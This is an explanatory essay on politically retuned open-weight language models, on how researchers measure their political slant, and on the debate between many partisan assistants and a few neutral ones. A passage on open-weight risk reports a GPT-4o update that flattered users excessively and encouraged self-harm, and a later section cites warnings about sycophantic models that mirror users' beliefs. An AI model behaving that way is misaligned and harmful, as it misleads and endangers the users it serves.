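# Politically retuned versions of open-weight AI models and what they mean for pluralism

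## Open-weight models, their derivatives and the dispute over them

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its weights are a very large set of numbers that encode what it has learned, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A derivative is a model made by further training, editing or merging another model's weights. The model it came from is its base model, whether or not that model could already hold a conversation.

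Political retuning is further training whose purpose or effect is to change the political, national or religious views a model expresses. Companies and universities have retuned models in opposite directions, and their work bears on a wider dispute over whether people who disagree about politics are better served by many openly partisan AI assistants or by a few designed to be fair to everyone.

### What publishing the weights allows

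*Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on open-weight AI from the Centre for Future Generations, puts weights at the centre of the argument about openness because whoever has them can reuse, modify or adapt the model. According to the Frontier AI Trends Report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), people who hold a copy can run it privately without sending data back to the provider, adapt it to a particular task, and pay only for the computing. The provider also cannot later change or withdraw the copy. This last benefit matters most for politics, because a developer who dislikes what a party has made of its model may protest or invoke its licence but cannot switch the copy off.

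The strongest models are still closed, though the gap is small. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the institute's estimate that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A political movement that retunes an open-weight model can still end up with a capable one.

### Ways to change a model's politics

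The lightest method is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, which leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can use it to instruct the model to answer as a socialist, for example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a system prompt to ask for political balance, and in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) it calls the method effective but not foolproof. Models also drift away from prompted characters. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of chatbot design, cites work that found marked drift within about eight turns of conversation. Anyone who downloads the model without the prompt gets its original politics.

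Every other method changes the weights. In fine-tuning, the maker collects questions with the answers it wants, and training adjusts the weights to make answers of that kind more likely. To save money, many makers train only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights fixed. In preference training, people or another model mark one of two answers as better, and training makes the model favour answers like the better one over answers like the worse one. Anthropic's "character training", a related method, rewards responses that come closer to written traits, including a wish to sound neither conservative nor liberal. A party could use the same method to train in the opposite trait.

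Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher, usually a stronger model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives a narrower technical definition, in which the student learns the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word instead of only its final text. A political retuner can use distillation as a shortcut by instructing a strong model to write thousands of answers in a party's voice and training a smaller model on them. The behaviour that the system prompt produced in the strong model is then built into the smaller model's weights. In direct editing, the retuner uses no example answers but looks for the parameters most closely tied to a behaviour, such as refusing to discuss a massacre, and alters or deletes them.

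Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that no neutral original of a model exists to go back to. The early training on large amounts of text already carried the norms and omissions of its sources, and fine-tuning and preference training then change the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. In DeepSeek's own app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. A downloaded copy runs without those filters but keeps the refusals and party-line answers that training put into the weights. Other groups have since reduced these by fine-tuning the model and by editing it directly.

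### The kinds of retuned model

A partisan assistant argues from or for one political side, whether its maker retuned the model or only wrote a system prompt. Arya, the chatbot of the American social network Gab, is a right-wing example. A nationalist or religious model adopts the view of a nation or a faith, as when a seminary trains a model to answer moral questions from doctrine. A state-censored model refuses to say what a government wants unsaid or gives the official version. One example is DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei and Zhejiang University trained to avoid politically sensitive topics. A de-censored model is a derivative that answers questions its base model refused or answered with a state's official line. The best-known is R1 1776, the American company Perplexity's modified version of DeepSeek-R1.

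The last label needs some care, because if Lin is right that there is no neutral core, removing one government's line replaces it with someone else's idea of a straight answer. The new answers may well be much more accurate, but the model has still been retuned. Refusal counts can also miss information guidance, a form of censorship that steers what readers conclude by choosing and framing facts, because a model tuned this way may answer every question it gets.

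### How researchers measure political slant

Most published scores come from forced-choice questionnaires, above all the Political Compass Test, a website that dates from 2001. Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each of 62 propositions, with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers place them between −10 and +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

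*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes in wording could reverse the answers OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave on the Political Compass Test. The model agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten near-identical wordings, it contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a change of wording could move its overall position further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart. When asked to write a blog post or an opinion piece, GPT-3.5 also mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly endorsed in the multiple-choice version.

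GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the questionnaire is also part of the problem. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the questionnaire's scoring formula and ran eight newer open-weight models through 300 sampled set-ups each, in 14 languages. They calculated that a respondent who always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about (0, +4.36), which looks firmly authoritarian but reflects only the order of the options. Random answers average to the exact centre. The smallest model they tested scored near the centre for this reason, as its answers pointed in the expected direction only half the time.

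The larger models did respond to content, and most leaned libertarian-left. The researchers also instructed the largest Gemma model to be a centrist. It then chose the "strongly" options for about a quarter of the propositions, down from around 60%, but the direction of its answers barely changed. A developer could therefore bring a model's score closer to the middle by teaching it to use milder language.

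*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent yardstick for comparisons across millions of responses, where free text would cost too much, and cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on different questionnaires. This is a fair defence of using the test to measure large differences between models that answered under the same varied conditions, but it does little to justify relying on a single coordinate from a single prompt.

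Fine-tuning an open-weight model can shift its scores on a political test even when the training text is neutral. For *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of four small open-weight models on eight datasets, one politically charged and one neutral for each of four ordinary tasks, such as classification and summarisation. They then gathered 2,693 test results under different prompts and generation settings. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, made little difference. Prompt wording significantly affected the economic and social scores of all four models, and so did fine-tuning, except for Falcon's economic score. Whether the training text was political made no consistent difference. Mistral's scores shifted significantly after all eight datasets, and Llama 3's social score shifted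 after all four neutral datasets but only three of the four political ones.

This undercuts the common inference that if a model's compass score moves after training on a movement's writings, the writings caused the change. A careful study needs a comparison derivative that had the same amount of training on neutral text. Partisan text may still have a special effect, since the tasks were not advocacy and a tally of significant shifts counts marginal and enormous changes alike. On the classification task, for example, Gemma's social score moved only marginally after neutral text but unmistakably after political text.

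The main alternative is to let models write freely and score what they write. OpenAI took this route in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic in five versions that run from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model grades the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
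- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing without good reason

This method is closer to ordinary use, and it can catch selective framing that agree-or-disagree items miss. Its main weakness is that the judge may have its own slant. OpenAI, for example, used one of its own models to grade its other models.

Researchers have found partial remedies. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) takes the median score from three AI judges that do not know which model wrote the answer, and human annotators check a subset. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, rescores everything with a second judge from a different model family. It also found that hiding the countries' names in a sample of answers changed the scores little.

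Matched pairs of prompts narrow the judge's task. The tester makes the same request from two opposing sides, such as asking for one essay in favour of Republican health policy and another in favour of Democratic health policy, and compares the help each receives. Anthropic's version has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A grader model rates whether the two replies match in depth and evidence, whether they acknowledge counterarguments, and whether either is a refusal. Two graders from different companies agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the samples, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Graders with high agreement can still differ over what counts as fair. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, OpenAI's grader sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The test also covers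 mainly American politics and uses only single exchanges, so it would miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

Another method, from *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026), measures how well a model predicts each party's own texts, without asking it any questions. The basic measure is perplexity. For a text *t* of *L* tokens (words or word fragments), it is 2 raised to the power −(1/*L*) log₂ *P*(*t*), where *P*(*t*) is the probability the model gives the text. Lower values mean that the text is more familiar to the model. To compare party families across ten languages, Lerner and Yvon ranked five families by a related measure that counts characters instead of tokens, on a scale where equal treatment would give each family 2 points out of 4. Social democrats scored 3.0 or more, and nationalist and radical-right parties 0.8 or less.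 The method avoids the wording problem and needs no judge. However, it measures familiarity, and a model that predicts a party's texts poorly can still summarise its programme fairly when a user asks.

### Two senses of pluralism

Both sides of the dispute appeal to pluralism but mean different things by it. Pluralism across assistants means that people can find diverse views by choosing among many assistants with different values, much as a newsstand carries papers with different editorial lines. Pluralism within an assistant means that a single assistant presents many reasonable positions or adapts to them.

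*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three versions of the second arrangement. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" (the range of opinion a public finds acceptable), sets out all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model answers faithfully from whichever perspective the user picks. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. For the first, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance. For the second, someone has to decide which perspectives users may pick, and for the third, which population to match.

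Some designs fall between pluralism within one assistant and pluralism across several. Ghosh and colleagues propose an interface that shows several characters side by side, typically with one model behind them all. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, joins a general model to others that represent particular communities, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to train the same range of views into one small model. Pluralism within an assistant can give users an opposing view in the same conversation, while pluralism across assistants requires someone who uses only one of them to look for that view elsewhere.

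### The question in dispute

The dispute is over whether a plural society does better with many assistants that declare their loyalties or with central neutrality, in which a few widely used assistants each try to be fair to all sides. The large developers have mostly chosen central neutrality, at least in what they publish. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". That choice is itself under political pressure, and Fortune (2025) put Anthropic's announcement of its even-handedness scores in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how far anyone should trust a handful of companies to define fairness, and no experiment will settle that part, but much of the rest depends on facts.

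The dispute depends partly on cost. If retuning is cheap and leaves a model's other abilities intact, small communities can have assistants of their own, and so can propagandists. If it damages accuracy or safety, users get an assistant that shares their politics but is less accurate or less safe. It also matters how much of a base model's politics survives in its derivatives, since a hundred partisan assistants built on the same three or four models might differ less than their labels suggest. Audience size matters too, because retuned models that hardly anyone uses can neither enrich public debate nor split it.

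The sharpest factual disagreement is over how a slanted assistant affects its users. Supporters of declared loyalties expect users to discount a known bias, as newspaper readers are supposed to do, while opponents expect these assistants to persuade users and entrench their views. The case for central neutrality also depends on the large assistants being neutral, or nearly so, in practice. If they lean and users think they are impartial, the realistic choice is between declared and undeclared slants.

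## The case for many assistants with declared values

### LeCun's comparison with a free press

The best-known advocate of many assistants is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta. He now advises the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition that promotes open-source AI. LeCun gave a keynote at UN headquarters in New York on 23 June 2026, as Richardson reports in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (2026). In the transcript that Belshaw published in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he predicts that AI assistants will soon stand between people and nearly all the information they receive, and says that "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system". He thinks that if a handful of American and Chinese companies make all the assistants, their biases will reach everyone and endanger culture, political opinion and democracy. He therefore argues that people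 need a wide choice of assistants for the same reason that they need a diverse press.

Most countries cannot afford to build a leading model alone, so LeCun wants them to build one together. In Project Tapestry, which he launched with the AI Alliance in April 2026, each participant would train on its own texts and share only the resulting parameters. Anyone could then fine-tune the common model. According to Maddyness, LeCun said at the VivaTech conference that people could tailor their assistants to their language, culture, "value system, political views, and interests".

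Lin's point that no model has a neutral original supports LeCun's premise. But it does not follow that all assistants are equally biased, and a small unintended lean may do less harm than a large deliberate one. LeCun also concedes the practical difficulty that people "will just use the best system that's around", and he rates the existing national models as good but not at the top. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) states the same condition more bluntly: "There is no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance."

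### Why partisan builders build

Andrew Torba, who runs Gab and its chatbot Arya, starts from much the same premise as LeCun. *Why The Worldview of The People Building AI Matters* (Torba, 2023) argues that the values of an AI's builders will "inevitably and unavoidably" shape it, so people should know who the builders are. In an earlier post, reported by Thalen in the Daily Dot, Torba complained that every existing system had a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview", an antisemitic description, and called on Christians to build an alternative without "hate speech" filters. The blurb for an episode of his *Parallel Polis Podcast* invites listeners to imagine an AI that "reflects your Christian values".

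According to the Hoover Institution, David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, found that popular models consistently expressed left-of-centre views and responded by making three demonstration models, one right-leaning, one left-leaning and one "depolarizing".

Some alternative chatbots don't declare a political side. Newstalk ZB's *Too woke for them* reports that Donald Trump's media company promised "direct, reliable answers" when it launched an AI search tool on Truth Social, although many of the answers linked to conservative outlets. A product like this adds to the number of assistants but doesn't support the argument from disclosure, because it doesn't declare a slant that users could take into account.

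### Individual choice and national self-determination

LeCun argues that each person should be able to choose an assistant that suits their values. He also argues, on the basis of a different right, that a nation or community should be able to have an assistant that reflects its language and way of life, whatever an American company thinks of it.

Advocates of national models usually begin with language. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, quotes Singapore's digital minister as saying that Western models trained mainly on English "will perhaps not meet the requirements of Singapore as well as our neighboring countries". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that a similar problem affects values. A model trained heavily on American text, it argues, takes on the values of the people who write most of the internet and barely reflects the values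 of people with little access to it. As a remedy, it proposes value pluralism, the view that conflicting values can each be legitimate. Value pluralism differs from relativism, which denies that people can share any standards.

Supporters of self-determination also want a say in how a model is made. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) states: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." Ganesh Ramakrishnan of BharatGen, an Indian national AI project, argues in a piece for the AI Alliance that a system kept within the country is sovereign only if it is also a "glass box" that people can see into. By this standard, downloading someone else's weights is not enough. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the developer of an open-weight model may still hide its training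 data and history.

The individual and communal claims are compatible when the opponent is a foreign company, but they conflict when a member of the community dissents. Suppose a religious community trains an assistant on its doctrine and puts it in its schools and clinics, and one member has stopped believing. Under the individual claim, that member is entitled to a different assistant. Under the communal claim, the community is entitled to decide what its shared assistant teaches, and an outsider's chatbot that contradicts it looks like the interference that self-determination was meant to stop.

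LeCun speaks of tailoring assistants to a person's political views, but he also lists governments among those who would fine-tune the shared model "to serve a particular population". Such fine-tuning carries a real risk. Colville and colleagues cite cases in India, Malaysia and the UAE in which local developers adapted Chinese models in ways that censored human rights content or promoted narrower definitions of rights. The models they examined include NurAI, a Malaysian assistant for Muslims.

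A national assistant can satisfy both versions if it adds to people's options, as a public broadcaster does in a country with private channels. It fails the individual version once the government blocks the alternatives or makes its own assistant compulsory. Open weights give dissenters some protection, since anyone with the hardware can run another model in private, but they are little help to people whose language only the government's model handles well.

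### Declared bias and hidden bias

The case for disclosure is that every assistant has a slant, and users who know what it is can allow for it instead of taking it for fact. American conservatives complain of such a slant in the large chatbots. David Bozell, president of the right-leaning Media Research Center, told Fox News that they "can no longer be considered neutral and cannot be trusted". DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes a similar proposal for encyclopedias from Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia. He proposes parallel articles with declared viewpoints, which might mean separate "pro-life" and "pro-choice" entries on an abortion-related topic.

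A political label helps users only if it is accurate, and Arya's may not be. According to the Foundation to Combat Antisemitism (FCAS), Torba told users that Arya was the only model to test consistently in the right-wing quadrant of the political compass. Yet in a Washington Post test that Digital Trends describes in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions*, Arya frequently gave left-leaning answers. A user who corrected for a right-wing slant would have adjusted those answers in the wrong direction. FCAS also found no public information about how Gab trained or moderated the model, so Gab had declared the model's politics without disclosing how they shaped its answers.

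### No single point of capture

If a few companies make the assistants that nearly everyone uses, a government that wants to influence what people read has only those companies to pressure. American politicians have already tried to pressure them. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* recounts how Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies in 2025 to find out whether the Biden administration had pushed them to censor their AI products. Missouri's attorney general then threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over their chatbots' treatment of Trump.

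A government can use even a demand for neutrality to influence the politics of AI models. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, from Brookings, describes a White House order that sought to restrict federal purchases to models that showed "ideological neutrality" but counted concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. This gives companies that want government contracts a reason to adopt the government's idea of the centre.

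Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both worldwide and called the order disproportionate, as Stanciuc reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026). Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described the European reaction as a "wake-up call". The stated reason was national security, not political slant, but for advocates of national models the episode still supported their case, because people outside the United States lost the service through a decision they had no say in.

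Publishing weights does not remove the political pressure on whoever trains the base model. When Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 in 2025, it advertised that the model's political lean was "comparable to Grok", Elon Musk's chatbot. An opinion piece in The New Republic described this as surrender to a conservative campaign. If that is right, everyone who built on Llama 4 started with a model that already reflected Meta's concession.

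Dispersal, which keeps governments from switching a model off, also keeps its developer from repairing it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit open weights with decentralising power but illustrate this problem by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Nor could the developer of a partisan derivative withdraw it after finding a dangerous flaw.

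### Different models, different errors

Supporters of many assistants also worry about monoculture, in which everyone depends on similar systems that go wrong in the same way. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes this partly to preference training, which usually fits a model to people's average preferences, smoothing over legitimate differences between groups. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun, speaking at VivaTech, blamed the industry's habits, because the large laboratories recruit the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks. He was criticizing their shared faith in language models, but the same habits could plausibly produce similar politics.

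Variety among assistants makes mistakes easier to notice, provided that someone compares the answers, though it does not make any single assistant more accurate. Suppose that three assistants each get a certain kind of question wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only one time in a thousand, and the rest of the time someone who asks all three will get at least one correct answer. If their errors share a cause, all three may be wrong together one time in ten.

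LeCun's own plan to fine-tune many assistants from one common model is in tension with this argument, because the assistants could differ in their declared values and still share that model's factual mistakes and blind spots. Project Tapestry would reduce this risk by drawing on more countries' texts, but independent errors would require several base models trained separately.

### The economics of slanted news

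*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005), an economic model of the press, assumes that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to please them. Newspapers do this by choosing which details to include, without inventing any. When unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, for example, one paper can run "Recession Fears Grow" and quote a gloomy economist beside a photograph of a queue for benefits, while another can run "Turnaround in Sight" and quote a cheerful stock-market strategist.

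In the model, a newspaper receives data *d* and adds a slant *s*, so it publishes the news *n* = *d* + *s*. A reader with belief *b* who pays a price *P* gets this much satisfaction:

*u* − χ*s*² − φ(*n* − *b*)² − *P*

Here *u* is the value of having any news at all, χ is the reader's dislike of slanting, and φ is the reader's dislike of news that contradicts their beliefs. If φ is zero, readers want only information, and newspapers report the data unaltered whether or not they have competitors. Otherwise each outlet picks a location *B*, the belief it leans towards, and reports a weighted average of that location and the data:

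*n* = [φ/(χ + φ)]*B* + [χ/(χ + φ)]*d*

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's simplest case, χ and φ both equal 1, so each report is the average of the outlet's location and the data. Readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 (the economy is in trouble) to +1 (it is thriving). A single outlet that wants to sell to all of them locates at 0. If the true data are mildly good, with *d* = 0.5, it reports 0.25. Even the outlet in the middle is inaccurate, because it understates both good and bad news.

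Two competing outlets locate at −3/2 and +3/2, further out than their most extreme readers, because they can each charge more when they are far apart. If they were close together, they would have to undercut each other to win the readers between them. The table applies the paper's formulas to an outlet on the left whose rival stays at +3/2, after both have adjusted their prices.

| Location of left outlet | Its price | Its share of readers | Revenue per reader in the market |
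|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 62.5% | 1.17 |
| −1 | 2.71 | 54.2% | 1.47 |
| −3/2 | 3.00 | 50.0% | 1.50 |
| −2 | 3.21 | 45.8% | 1.47 |

The left outlet would have more readers at the centre but earn less from them. It could charge a higher price at −2 but would lose too many readers for the move to pay.

With the data still at 0.5, the left outlet now reports −0.5 and the right outlet reports +1. Someone who reads only one of them is worse informed than a reader of the single central paper, but a careful reader of both can do better than either by combining their facts. The left outlet omits some of the good news and the right outlet some of the bad, so the two accounts together let the reader recover the true 0.5. Averaging the two reports would give 0.25, the same figure the central outlet printed. When the data are extreme enough (beyond 3/2 in either direction), both outlets tone them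 down, and the careful reader learns only as much as the less slanted outlet reports.

The formula also shows how much disclosure helps. A reader who knows that an outlet has a slant of +3/2 can double its report of +1 and subtract 3/2 to recover the data, 0.5. A reader who wrongly believes that the outlet's slant is 0 will conclude that the data are 2. Knowing the slant corrects the overall impression, but the reader still needs the other paper for the facts that the outlet left out.

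The model fits chatbots poorly in several ways. Its rival outlets take more extreme positions than their readers so they can charge higher prices, but many assistants are free. If prices were fixed at zero, two competitors would compete only for a larger audience, which would draw them towards the centre. According to Mullainathan and Shleifer, a company that owned both outlets would still give them different slants, but neither would be more extreme than the company's most extreme readers. One firm offering several political personas might therefore be less extreme than rival firms with one each. The cross-checking result also depends on outlets omitting facts but never inventing them, whereas language models sometimes invent them.

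The demand for slant may be weaker too. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and Independents seemed to prefer less slanted answers from AI models on political questions. If people choose assistants on that basis, φ is small and the commercial pressure towards extremes largely disappears. But people may say in a survey that they want balance and still return to the assistant that agrees with them.

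In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, when all readers share a belief, two competing newspapers slant towards it exactly as far as a monopolist would, and competition only lowers their prices. Their suggested example of where this is likely is foreign affairs. This is the model's most relevant result for national assistants, because a country could have ten home-made assistants that all give the same account of a hostile neighbour.

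### What drove newspapers' slant

American rules on media ownership rest on the belief that many owners produce many viewpoints. In 1945 the Supreme Court preferred "a multitude of tongues" to "any kind of authoritative selection". Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant*, tested this belief using data on 429 US daily newspapers. They first found phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other. In 2005, for instance, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then scored each paper's news coverage by how closely its wording resembled each party's.

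Newspapers' slant depended far more on their readers than on their owners. The politics of a paper's local market explained about 20% of the variation in slant, while the identity of its owner explained about 4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On average, papers' slant was close to the most profitable level. To check that papers had not created their readers' politics, Gentzkow and Shapiro used local church attendance, which a newspaper is unlikely to change, as a stand-in for political leaning and got a similar result. They also found no sign that local elected officials pulled coverage towards their own party.

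*Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2014) found that US newspapers in the early twentieth century used their politics to set themselves apart from competitors, much as the theory predicts.

If AI companies behave like these newspapers, adding more of them will widen the range of views only where users already disagree. That weakens the claim that having many builders guarantees a wide range of views, but it does not affect the argument about capture. There are reasons to expect owners to matter more in AI. A movement, a church or a ministry may accept a small audience in order to say what it believes, which a newspaper chain would not. The study also left out the four papers with national markets, such as the *New York Times* and *USA Today*, which are more like a chatbot that anyone can use than a local daily is.

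### Users who never compare, and replies that nobody else sees

Most people do not read two newspapers to check one against the other, and there is little reason to expect them to compare chatbots. This is a serious objection because, in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, the benefit of having differently slanted outlets goes to a reader who compares them, whom they call hypothetical. The ordinary reader of one slanted outlet ends up worse off.

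One reply is that a few people can compare assistants for everyone else. Mullainathan and Shleifer cite the Monica Lewinsky affair, in which the left-wing press found material in President Clinton's defence and the right-wing press found evidence against him, until much of the truth was public. Another reply is to build the comparison into the product, as Ghosh and colleagues propose with an interface that shows different voices side by side. Modular Pluralism could supply the voices, since its general model can summarise the community models' outputs, select the most relevant one or blend their predictions. This would probably help more people than relying on them to compare assistants themselves, but someone has to choose which voices appear, which brings the proposal much closer to pluralism within a single assistant.

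The second objection is to the comparison with the press. A newspaper prints the same article for everybody, so rivals can quote it and critics can correct it, but an assistant writes a new reply for each user, and usually nobody else sees it. LeCun himself expects assistants to hear what their users hear and become their "best digital friend", and people are usually less suspicious of a friend's advice than of an editorial. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that users whose values are rare in the training data may get "a model that mirrors back whatever the user already believes".

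In the news model, such an assistant would take the position of each user's own belief. Its slant would be milder than that of two rival papers, because it would never go beyond the user's position. But it would have no fixed position to declare, and others would have no common text to check.

Open weights offer a partial answer, because researchers can download a published derivative, ask it the questions its users ask, and publish the results, as they have with DeepSeek-R1. They cannot see private conversations or any instructions an app has added, and Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are hard to track once they spread. A partisan builder could also train its assistant to echo its users less. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* recommends that an assistant mark the limits of its perspective, point out where values conflict, and change its position for good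 reasons rather than under pressure from the user. An openly socialist or Catholic assistant could do this and keep its declared values, but its builder would have to want users who sometimes disagree with it.

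## The case for a few assistants that aim at neutrality

### A shared account of what happened

Advocates of central neutrality start from the ordinary user, who uses only one assistant and will hear opposing views from it only if it presents them. They add that people who disagree about what to do still need a common account of what has happened. If one group's assistant says that a higher minimum wage eliminated thousands of jobs, and another group's says that it eliminated none, the two groups will struggle even to begin arguing about whether the increase was worth it.

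Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, base their argument on conflict mediation, where neutrality helps keep the trust of both sides. They would rather have one AI source that everyone trusts than several that hostile groups trust separately. They accept good arguments for assistants built for advocacy, but they consider also having a number of broadly trusted models "an essential public good". They concede that a mediator with close ties to one side can sometimes succeed, so an openly partisan assistant might in principle win wide trust.

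In the China Media Project's report, Colville and colleagues extend the worry to whole countries. They tested models from ten companies, including new models built on Chinese ones, and found that none was completely free of Chinese information guidance. Licences for Chinese open-weight models don't require a company to disclose which model its product runs on, so people may read a government's official position without knowing where it came from. Colville and colleagues suspect that the spread of these models could further fragment the global information sphere. They add that governments' demand for "sovereign" AI and people's growing reliance on chatbots create the conditions for more state control over information. Wang (2026), in *The Global Danger of China's State-Controlled AI Models*, complains that the debate has focused on economic competition and national security and neglected this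 danger.

The China Media Project's evidence is about what models write, and the idea that whole populations will drift apart as a result is still a forecast. The project's example also shows that a country can have very little fragmentation and still be badly misinformed, because information guidance is meant to steer a whole public towards one version of events. The case for central assistants therefore depends on their being independent and open to correction as well as widely used.

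American broadcasting offers a precedent. Free Systems recounts that from 1949 the Fairness Doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, partly because there were too few frequencies for the market to supply every argument. Many people believe that broadcasters responded by avoiding controversy. The scarcity argument applies only loosely to chatbots, since anyone can launch one. However, few organisations can afford to train a leading model.

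### Checking a handful of companies

Outside examiners can regularly test half a dozen large assistants, but not thousands of derivatives. When they find a fault in a large assistant, its developer can correct it for every user at once. Critics can also hold a company to the standards it publishes. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) justifies this by arguing that widely used systems need "a clear public framework".

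So far, though, developers have done much of the checking themselves. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compares this to companies auditing their own accounts. The paper was written for Forum AI, which builds independent evaluations and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the comparison is reasonable. As an alternative, the paper proposes interviewing experts chosen for their range of outlooks. Staff then turn the experts' reasoning into written standards, a second group of experts labels AI answers by those standards, and engineers adjust an automated judge until it reproduces the labels.

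Experts can agree fairly well on what a neutral news answer looks like. In a trial on AI news reporting, their agreement about neutrality reached 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge scored 0.86 out of 1 against their consensus. If experts still disagree after a larger panel has considered a case, Forum AI decides it by majority vote, which is practical but hard to call neutral.

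### Four meanings of neutrality, applied to the minimum wage

Auditors also need a definition of "neutral", because the word has several meanings that lead to different answers. Stray and colleagues studied 20 questions, including whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The table outlines how an assistant might answer that question under four definitions.

| Meaning of neutrality | Outline of the answer |
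|---|---|
| Declining to take sides | Explains what a minimum wage is and who sets it, and offers no view on raising it |
| Equal treatment of matched requests | Gives a supporter an essay on low pay and living costs, and gives an opponent an equally good essay on lost jobs and small firms |
| The range of reasonable views | Sets out the cases for $15, for a smaller rise, for regional rates and for no federal minimum, with the evidence for each |
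| Equal approval | Gives each side's best case in a short paragraph and ends on the trade-off, in wording that supporters and opponents approve of equally |

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an assistant can decline to answer, refusal and avoidance. Refusal is easy to understand but can hurt people who need information, such as members of a minority group who want to know their rights. Avoidance means giving related facts without answering the question, but even those facts can suggest a position. For example, stating the current minimum wage may sound like endorsing it.

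A stricter version of neutrality would forbid the assistant to change anyone's mind. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, rejects this because a model trained to have no effect on opinions would have to hide good arguments or even lie. In the later study, one participant who had read a Gemini answer about the minimum wage remarked, "It can hurt people as well," an argument that an assistant that never persuaded anyone would have had to withhold.

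Equal treatment is easier to test, as Anthropic does with matched pairs of prompts. The test works well when both sides have comparable evidence, but when they don't, an honest assistant may fail because one of its essays is better supported. Fisher and colleagues describe a related standard, uniform neutrality, under which the assistant gives the same answer whoever asks. They write it as *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*), where *M* is the model, *x* is the question, and *K* and *L* are two sets of information about the user. An assistant that urged everyone to support a $15 minimum wage would meet this standard.

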